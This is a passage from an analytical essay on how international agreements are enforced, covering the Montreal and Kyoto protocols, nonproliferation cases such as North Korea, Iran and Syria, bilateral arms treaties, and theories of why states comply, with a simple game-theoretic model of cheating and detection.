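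Hathaway and Shapiro apply the idea too broadly when they extend it to the International Court of Justice. They argue that a state that accepts the Court's jurisdiction loses part of its immunity as a penalty for a breach. But such a state consented before any breach, and nobody excludes it from anything. The idea is most useful for treaties that withhold something from states that breach them.

### The Montreal Protocol

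Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These gases destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Every country benefits when others stop using CFCs, whether or not it stops too, so each has a reason to let the others bear the cost.

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to penalize countries that did not join. Article 4 required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and, after an amendment, to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Parties also banned imports of non-parties' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-party could keep trading only by proving that it obeyed the same limits. A country that stayed outside lost suppliers and customers, and these losses grew with every country that joined. South Korea, a growing exporter of cars and refrigerators, joined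 in 1992.

Poor countries had done little to deplete the ozone layer, and India and China would not join the Montreal Protocol without help. The original agreement already gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the parties added a fund to pay the additional costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion. Every UN member is now a party.

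It is hard to say how much of this success the trade ban explains. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Rich countries also had much to gain from preventing skin cancer, even if others did nothing. These conditions made the protocol easier to comply with, so it might have done fairly well with a weaker penalty. But the ban removed the main incentive to stay out, which was the chance to attract the factories that the parties were closing.

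A party that cannot meet its obligations may report itself to a committee of ten governments, and another party or the protocol's secretariat may also raise the case. The committee works out a plan with the offender and makes recommendations to all the parties, who can offer help, issue a warning or suspend the offender's rights under the protocol, including the right to trade.

Russia was the first serious test of this procedure. Industrial countries had to stop making and using CFCs by 1996, apart from a few exempt uses. In May 1995 Russia and four other countries in the region warned that, with their economies in crisis, they might miss the deadline. That December the parties adopted UNEP's *Decision VII/18* over Russia's objections. It let Russia export the chemicals to former Soviet neighbours such as Belarus and Ukraine, but only if they were not re-exported to other parties. It also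 made foreign aid depend on Russia's answers to any questions about its annual reports. Smugglers were then selling cheap Russian CFCs in the West, so other governments had their own reasons to want these limits.

According to UNEP, the UN's environment agency, Russia's consumption of CFCs, weighted by the harm they do to ozone, fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. Consumption was still far above the limit, and Russia expected to remain in breach until at least 2000. Donors then paid to close its factories through a World Bank scheme, in addition to $10 million from another international fund. The environmental news site edie reported that the closures would remove half of the world's capacity to make CFCs and related gases. Russia ended production in 2000. Money probably did more than the threat of exclusion, but the export limits reduced Russia's profit from delay, and the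 conditions on aid gave it a reason to report honestly.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American atmospheric scientist, and his colleagues reported that annual emissions of the gas CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. All parties to the protocol should have stopped producing it by 2010. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency contacted Chinese foam makers, several of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and other scientists traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan.

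China inspected factories, destroyed illegal stocks and promised better monitoring. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their earlier level. The other parties never suspended China's trading rights.

Private firms had broken the rules in this case, and China's government had no strong interest in protecting them. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of what the parties could do if a large state itself wanted to produce a banned gas. The case does show the value of evidence that the suspect cannot control. The emissions drifted across borders, so scientists could measure them without China's permission.

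### How Canada escaped the Kyoto penalty

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries for 2008 to 2012. As a penalty, for every tonne a country emitted above its limit, an enforcement panel would deduct 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period. The extra 30 per cent was much like interest on a loan.

The penalty depended on the offender accepting a limit for the next period. Governments negotiated each new limit, so an offender could ask for a generous one that cancelled the deduction, or refuse to take one at all. The protocol also required an amendment to make such penalties legally binding, but the parties never adopted one.

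Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to reduce its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were 17 per cent above it. On 12 December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, saying that compliance would cost about C$14 billion. The protocol required a year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the five-year commitment period ended. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for what it did as a party. But Canada's limit covered the full five years, so it left before it had broken its promise. It also had no allowance for the next period from which a penalty could be deducted.

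The enforcement panel had more success with a smaller penalty. It suspended Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and several others from trading emission allowances because of faults in their emissions accounts, and restored their rights after they corrected the accounts. Romania and Ukraine had large surpluses to sell, and better bookkeeping cost them much less than Canada would have had to pay.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 abandoned penalties. Each country chooses its own target and must report on its progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target. Article 15 creates a committee of twelve experts that must act in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. It can ask why a country has not submitted a target and help it to write one. Nearly every state joined, and many would not have accepted stronger terms. But the other parties have nothing to withhold from a country that misses its target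 or leaves. The United States left for a second time in January 2026 and lost only its place in the agreement's meetings and procedures. Some governments are now imposing costs outside the agreement. The EU's carbon levy, for example, raises the price of imported steel and cement from countries that do not charge their producers for emissions.

### What exclusion requires

CITES, a 1973 treaty on trade in endangered species, shows how exclusion can work on a modest scale. Parties may trade a listed plant or animal only with official papers. If a country does not enforce the rules, the treaty's governing bodies can recommend that all parties suspend wildlife trade with it until it complies. In March 2023 they recommended suspending trade with Mexico, which had failed to stop illegal fishing that was drowning the vaquita, a porpoise with about ten animals left. Mexico's exporters of crocodile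 skin and rare plants risked losing their markets. The suspension ended in less than three weeks, after Mexico submitted an acceptable plan, though policing at sea did not necessarily improve.

The table compares what each treaty can withhold and what happens to a state that leaves.

| Treaty | What an offender can lose | Effect of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| WTO | Trade rights equal to the harm | Loses all its WTO trade rights |
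| Montreal | Trade in controlled chemicals; aid | Faces the ban on trade with non-parties |
| Kyoto | Future emission allowances; the right to sell them | Escapes the deduction |
| Paris | Nothing | Loses its say in the agreement |
| CITES | Trade in listed species | Must still supply equivalent papers |

Exclusion works only if members can deny a benefit to one state while still providing it to others. Members can't stop a country that still uses CFCs from benefiting from a protected ozone layer, but they can refuse to buy its refrigerators. The target must also want the benefit. Hathaway and Shapiro point out that Myanmar was already so isolated in 2011 that other countries had little left to withdraw.

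A trade penalty works only if the target has few other sources for what it loses. If ninety countries stop selling a chemical and one large producer does not, the target buys from that producer, perhaps at a higher price. The Montreal Protocol's parties could cut off most alternative supplies because few countries made CFCs. Proposals to deny AI chips to a state likewise depend on how many countries can make them.

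Members will not keep excluding an offender if they lose more than they hope to gain by it. Suppose ninety countries each stop buying $10 million of goods a year from an offender. It loses $900 million in sales, while each of the others has to find a new supplier for only $10 million. But if the offender is the main customer or supplier of most of the ninety, they may suffer more than it does and prefer to overlook the breach. Hathaway and Shapiro concede that, for this reason, outcasting favours powerful states. Adding members helps against Mexico or South Korea but much less against the United States or China, whose departure would remove much of what the group has to offer.

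Finally, a state must not be able to escape the penalty by leaving the treaty. The Montreal Protocol lets a party withdraw with a year's notice, but the state then becomes a non-party and loses its trade in the controlled chemicals. The United Arab Emirates left CITES in 1988, but other parties still had to demand equivalent papers for its wildlife trade, and it rejoined in 1990. Most treaties let a state withdraw, and governments might refuse to join one that did not. A treaty can still make withdrawal less useful by requiring long notice, setting yearly limits so that a state can be in breach before it leaves, and obliging it to return equipment or materials it received as a member. The duty to return equipment and materials would matter most under a treaty that shares dangerous technology, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea said it was leaving in 2003.

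## How have agreements on dangerous weapons been enforced?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows only five of its parties to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The others promise not to acquire them and must accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting rules that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Those five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, so none of the others has a veto there, though it may have an ally that does.

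### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out what happens when a state breaks its safeguards agreement. Inspectors report to the director general, who reports to the 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must report this to the IAEA's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Article III.B.4 separately requires the IAEA to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence. The IAEA can only stop its technical help, ask for its equipment and materials back, and suspend a state's membership rights, so it has to leave sanctions to the Council.

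Governments vote in this procedure and do not treat every violator alike, although the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the procedure as clear and automatic in theory. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant. South Korea was cooperating by then, but it also had powerful allies on the Board.

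The VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance with nuclear safeguards agreements up to that year: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had disclosed their own past violations, so the UN Security Council had nothing left to enforce. Iraq had just lost the war over Kuwait and had to accept the Council's terms. Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) knew about it. The IAEA's Board reported Syria to the Council in 2011, but the Council took no action. North Korea and Iran both resisted for decades.

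### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its declarations until 1992. It told them that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, in a single operation. The inspectors took samples at the plant, and traces of material suggested several operations over several years. American satellite photographs showed two sites where North Korea seemed to have hidden the waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

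Article X allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must explain these events and give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, but it does not need anyone's approval.

The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April, less than a year after the first inspection. In May the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal, and China abstained even on that. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The American government considered bombing the reactor in 1994, but Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery and the government expected a war with hundreds of thousands of casualties, so it negotiated instead. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

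North Korea's nuclear freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused the country of secretly enriching uranium, and fuel deliveries stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It is doubtful that a state can save up notice in this way, and the other parties have never formally decided whether North Korea is still a member. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board reported the case to the Security Council again in February, but the Council still took no action.

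North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the UN Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions, thirteen years after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency first reported North Korea to it. The Council tightened the sanctions after later tests, and by the end of 2017 it had banned North Korea's main exports, including coal, iron, textiles and seafood. China, which buys most of North Korea's exports, voted for these measures. Official exports fell by about nine-tenths between 2016 and 2018, but North Korea already had nuclear weapons by then and kept them.

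The sanctions on North Korea have since weakened. Russia and China vetoed new sanctions in May 2022. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that a Russian veto in March 2024 ended the work of the UN experts who monitored the existing ones. Russia was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, in breach of an arms embargo it had voted for. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about fifty warheads.

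The inspectors acted quickly, but the Security Council waited to act until a nuclear test made the violation impossible to ignore. By then, North Korea had far more to lose by giving in than it would have had in 1993.

### Iran and the snapback

In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in Iran (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). The next year, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had concealed nuclear work from it for eighteen years. Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate first, so the Agency's Board of Governors waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance and until February 2006 to report it to the UN Security Council.

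In resolutions passed between 2006 and 2010, the UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused. Iran did not comply with most of these resolutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). By 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran negotiated more seriously after 2012, when American and European sanctions on its oil trade and banks cut its oil exports by about half. The governments negotiating with Iran also dropped their demand that it stop all enrichment.

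Under the deal of July 2015, Iran gave up almost all its enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accepted closer inspection. In return, it wanted the UN sanctions to end. But if the Security Council ended them and Iran then cheated, Russia or China could veto their return. If the Council left them in force until a later vote, the United States could veto their removal indefinitely. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, calls this the "reverse veto".

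The negotiators solved this with a device known as snapback, which the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) set out as follows:

- Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance".
- The Council then had thirty days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one, the Council's president had to.
- If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day.

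A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution. Galbraith calculates that the deal's complaint procedure extended the whole process to at least 65 days. The snapback power would expire on 18 October 2025.

Snapback could only restore all the sanctions at once, and Iran had warned that it would stop keeping its side of the deal if that happened, so snapback was of little use against small violations. It also didn't protect Iran when the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran was still complying, according to the IAEA's reports, and could only respond by breaking the limits itself, which it began to do in 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent used in weapons.

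In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback anyway. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, it argued that it had left only a non-binding political arrangement and still had its rights under the resolution. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, and the sanctions did not resume. The resolution's text gave the American argument some support, but the United States was asking others to enforce a deal it had abandoned.

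### The strikes on Iran and what followed

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The Board put off reporting the finding to the Security Council, according to a UK government statement (2025). Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States hit three nuclear sites on 22 June.

A finding of non-compliance does not entitle any government to use force. Israel called its attack on Iran pre-emptive self-defence, but even lawyers who accept that justification usually require the threatened attack to be imminent, and Iran had no nuclear weapon to use. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that attacks on peaceful nuclear sites violate the UN Charter. He repeated this in his report of November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

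The Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law that suspended cooperation. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, according to DiCarlo (2025), in *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback*. On 19 September the Council voted against adopting the resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted. A week later China and Russia proposed a six-month delay, which got only four votes, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports that the UN Secretariat considers the sanctions to have been back in force since 27 September.

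Russia and China deny that UN sanctions on Iran were restored. They argue that the three European governments had no right to trigger snapback, and that the resolution containing the snapback procedure expired in full on 18 October 2025. They have also kept the committee that supervises the sanctions from working. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that they opposed updates to the sanctions list and rejected the experts proposed by the Secretariat. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an American resolution to extend the experts' mandate, although eleven members voted for it. AP reports that France may now set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as other governments did for North Korea.

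The device worked as intended, because no veto could stop the sanctions from returning. But the committee still needed a chair, experts and an up-to-date list, and Russia and China could block all three, much as the United States blocked the appointment of judges at the World Trade Organization.

The Board finally reported Iran's non-compliance to the Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three (Russia, China and Niger), with eight abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described Council action as unlikely. The Council has little left to add anyway, since the governments that accept snapback already apply the old sanctions and the others would probably ignore new ones.

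By then, the United States and Israel had attacked Iran again, beginning a second war on 28 February 2026. Iran struck its Gulf neighbours and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. A ceasefire began in April, but no settlement has followed.

The bombing in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants, which twenty years of resolutions had not done, but it also left inspectors unable to see what remained. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms are still at one site but cannot verify this. In November it reported that it had visited only the Bushehr power plant and could not rule out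 that Iran had diverted material, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News).

On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). Russia, China and Iran answered that inspections could resume fully only after the fighting and all threats of new attacks had ended (Vestnik Kavkaza, *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*). Iran's safeguards agreement contains no such condition, but an inspected state will find it easier to refuse access if other governments have bombed the sites it declared.

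### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for its 193 parties. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria had not yet joined the convention on 21 August 2013, when the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syrian forces. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the convention within weeks. By mid-2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Syria probably agreed because of the American threat, although the UN Charter forbids such threats.

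Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons programme. In April 2017 sarin killed about ninety people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW team, which the Security Council had set up to identify the perpetrators of such attacks, blamed the Syrian government that October. In November Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The Council had promised in 2013 to impose measures if Syria broke its commitments, but Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions in February 2017.

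Other governments then moved the work to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. In June 2018 the parties to the convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible. Its new team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. A year later the parties suspended a member's rights for the first time, barring Syria from voting in the OPCW and from sitting on its Executive Council. The suspension did very little harm to President Bashar al-Assad's government. The United States had also fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in April 2017, but a year later another chemical attack killed more than forty people in Douma. Syria changed course only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government promised to help find and destroy the remaining chemical weapons.

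The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which nobody has used. Any party can demand one anywhere in another party's territory, at short notice, and the other party may not refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states historically do not make such demands when a great power backs the suspect. An accuser also risks finding nothing, revealing its intelligence sources and provoking a demand to inspect its own laboratories.

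In March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to confirm which substance it was, but did not request an inspection in Russia. Britain and more than twenty other countries then expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, a form of retorsion that required no formal finding against Russia. Russia denied responsibility and expelled a similar number.

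### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, but secretly enlarged its own biological weapons programme soon after signing. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation the following year but had no right to visit, and some American scientists found the meat explanation plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Russia then allowed some visits by British and American officials but never opened its main military laboratories to them.

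Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, a party that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, which may start an investigation. The Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation, and no state filed a complaint under the article for 47 years. Russia filed the first in October 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

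Governments negotiated for six years over an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme, because a small laboratory can make vaccines one month and weapons the next. It also argued that inspections would expose the secrets of American companies and defence research. Both objections were reasonable, but the parties still have no agreed way to confirm or rule out a suspected violation.

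### Treaties between two nuclear powers

Two states that sign an arms treaty usually inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015 and found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Satellites and other intelligence systems provide the remaining monitoring. All ten clauses they found that forbid interference with this monitoring are in bilateral treaties.

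The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in 2008. American intelligence had to detect the tests from a distance, and the United States did not accuse Russia publicly until July 2014. Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 kilometres, and complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The treaty had a joint commission for such disputes but gave nobody the authority to decide them.

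In February 2019 the United States suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended it too. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that it would have banned. Ending the treaty allowed the United States to build the kind of missile Russia had already built, but it also meant Russia no longer had to hide its own. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The United States withdrew partly because of Russia's breach and partly because it wanted similar missiles in Asia, since China had never been a party to the treaty.

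New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each under the treaty's counting rules. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Both countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. The United States declared Russia in non-compliance in January 2023, and in February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine.

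The American response was a rare textbook use of countermeasures in arms control. The United States stopped sending Russia certain data and notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It called these steps lawful countermeasures and said it would reverse them if Russia complied, but Russia did not. The information each side withheld was about equally valuable to both, so withholding it could not put much pressure on Russia.

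Russia and the United States both said they would still respect New START's limits on warheads, probably because neither wanted an expensive arms race. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, and neither country's nuclear arsenal has been under a legal limit since.

### Comparing the cases

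| Case | Time to detect the breach | Who judged | Veto or protector | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Under a year of inspections | IAEA Board | China, later also Russia | Aid for a freeze; sanctions after the first bomb test |
| Iran | About eighteen years | IAEA Board | Russia and China | Sanctions, a deal, then bombing |
| Syria | Days; up to three years to name the attacker | UN and OPCW teams | Russia | Loss of OPCW voting rights; missile strikes |
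| Soviet biological programme | More than fifteen years | Nobody | Its own veto | Diplomatic pressure |
| INF Treaty | Up to six years | Each party | Its own veto | End of the treaty |
| New START | At once | Each party | Its own veto | Withholding of data and visas |

Better detection would have helped most against the Soviet biological programme, which other governments suspected but could not prove until a scientist defected. In the cases of North Korea and Syria, governments had good evidence early but could not agree on how to respond. Impartial findings gave governments that wanted to impose sanctions a reason that others found hard to dismiss, but did not persuade states protecting a violator to stop.

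Governments also delayed in large part because responding could hurt them. Suspending Syria's voting rights harmed neither the governments that did it nor Assad. Sanctions might have hurt North Korea enough to matter in 1993, but China feared a collapse on its border and South Korea feared a war. The strikes on Iran did the most damage, both to Iran and to other countries, including the Gulf states that Iran attacked in return.

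The violators in these cases mostly made concessions when they got something in return. North Korea froze its reactor in exchange for fuel oil, Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons to avoid being bombed, and Iran limited enrichment to end sanctions. Pressure helped persuade each of them to negotiate. But the nuclear agreements lasted only as long as each side found them worth keeping, and the United States was the first to leave the one with Iran.

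## Why do states keep agreements nobody can force on them, and when do they stop?

Most agreements between states attract little attention because their parties keep them, unlike the nuclear agreements with North Korea and Iran, which broke down. Under such agreements, airliners cross borders, letters arrive, and diplomats live safely in hostile capitals. The American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that nearly all states keep nearly all their obligations nearly all the time. Many scholars accept this but disagree about the reasons. A state that complies for fear of retaliation may stop once it is strong enough to bear it, while one that never wanted to do what the agreement forbids may stop as soon as it does want to.

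### Three costs of breaking a promise

Andrew Guzman, an American lawyer and economist, assumed in *How International Law Works* (2008) that states are selfish and have no particular respect for law. According to Thompson's review of the book, Guzman thought such states would still often comply because of reciprocity, retaliation and reputation.

Suppose two neighbouring states agree to let each other's lorries cross the border quickly, and one of them starts holding lorries for days. The other may do the same (reciprocity). It may also put a tariff on the offender's cheese (retaliation), even though its own shoppers will pay more. A third country that was about to sign a similar agreement with the offender may decide not to, because the offender has damaged its reputation.

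Guzman conceded that reciprocity and retaliation are not very effective in treaties with many parties. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) doubts that either of them, or reputation, applies to the treaty that created the court. If one member refuses to arrest a suspect, the others gain nothing by sheltering suspects of their own.

That leaves reputation to explain much of why states comply with large treaties. But George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations. A government that misses its pollution targets may still be a reliable military ally, and its allies know this. A breach that nobody discovers also does no harm to a state's reputation.

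A state may also comply to protect a rule it values. *Precedent, Compliance, and Change in Customary International Law* argues that this helps explain why states follow unwritten rules, since a breach sets a precedent that other states can use. For example, a country whose navy depends on passing through foreign straits has a reason not to close its own.

### Breaches without bad faith

Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, thought that other scholars worried too much about cheating. In *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), they argued that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. They therefore treated both the claim that states usually comply and the claim that states break agreements whenever it suits them as starting assumptions.

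Chayes and Chayes traced most breaches to unclear treaties, governments that lack the means to comply, and social or economic changes that governments cannot control. Several of the disputes described earlier fit this account. France and the United States disagreed about changing aircraft in a third country because their agreement did not mention it, and Russia missed its deadline for ending CFC production during an economic collapse. In such cases money, technical help and better procedures for settling disputes may do more good than punishment. Chayes and Chayes also distrusted sanctions because only major powers can impose them alone, usually on weaker countries. They put more faith in openness, since a government expects to gain less from a breach it thinks others will discover.

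But some states break clear rules that they could have kept. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution was clearly worded, and its European parties had about a decade to reach their limits, yet some missed them. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme that it knew was banned.

### Pressure from inside the country

The political scientist Beth Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that a treaty can change what a government does even if no other state cares about a breach. Ratification puts the subject before parliament, gives lawyers an argument to use in court, and gives campaigners a promise they can hold the government to. She found the largest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where people had a reason to make demands and some freedom to make them.

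*Drivers of compliance with international human rights treaties*, an evidence review published by the British government, also found that compliance depends on domestic conditions, especially the strength of local campaign groups and their links with groups abroad. Some scholars expect democracies to comply more in general. In a 1998 review of the theories, Simmons noted that these arguments often rely on deeper factors, such as a society's liberal principles and beliefs.

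Domestic politics can also work against an agreement. Canada's government left the Kyoto Protocol to avoid the cost at home, and Texas executed José Medellín even though President Bush wanted it to obey the International Court of Justice. Campaigners are even less able to hold their government to an agreement on secret military work, because they may never learn of a violation.

### Promises that cost little

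Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, argued in *The Limits of International Law* (2005) that states often do what the law requires simply because it suits them. They thought, for example, that navies mostly spared coastal fishing boats in wartime when seizing them brought no military advantage, although lawyers had long cited this restraint as a legal custom. They accepted that two states can sustain real cooperation by responding to each other's conduct, but doubted that large groups can.

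In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made a similar argument against Chayes and Chayes. Governments choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. The paper's analogy is a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts to find out whether fewer rehearsals make orchestras worse. She finds no difference and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

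Downs and colleagues asked how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They thought most treaties require only modest changes, so a state gains little by cheating and others need little enforcement to stop it. They saw nothing wrong with such treaties, but objected to treating compliance with them as evidence that states would also keep much more demanding promises without enforcement.

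### A promise as a repeated game

The sceptics' argument depends on how much a state can gain by cheating and how much it can lose afterwards. A simple model called the repeated prisoner's dilemma makes this precise. According to Dai, the model has strongly influenced research on international institutions since the mid-1980s.

Suppose two states agree to limit a weapon. In each round, say a year, each state either keeps the limit or secretly breaks it. If both keep it, each receives a payoff R. If only one breaks it, that state receives a larger payoff, T, and the other receives the smallest, S. If both break it, each receives P, which is less than R. In a single round, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and receive P, although both would prefer R.

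If the game continues, a cheater may lose later what it gains now. Suppose each state keeps the limit until it discovers a breach, then abandons it for good. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives the next round compared with this one. A cheater receives T in each of the k rounds before the other side finds out, and P in every round after that.

- Keeping the limit is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d).
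- Cheating is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k]/(1 − d).

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k, which rearranges to:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, the right-hand side is 4/8, or 0.5. If detection takes one round, d must be at least 0.5. If it takes four, d must be at least about 0.84, because 0.84⁴ is roughly 0.5.

At d = 0.95, equivalent to an interest rate of about 5 per cent, restraint holds if detection takes no more than 13 years. Iran concealed nuclear work for about 18 years. A government may also care less about the future than an investor does. If it has a one-in-five chance of losing power each year and ignores what happens afterwards, its d falls to 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, and restraint holds only if detection takes no more than two years.

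The inequality also suggests when states will stop complying. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, became harder to sustain after its on-site inspections ended, because a breach would take longer to detect. The United States also gained less from complying as China, which was not a party, built missiles of the range the treaty covered.

Patience makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to cheat, neither gains by observing the agreed limit by itself, so mutual breach can last as long as mutual restraint.

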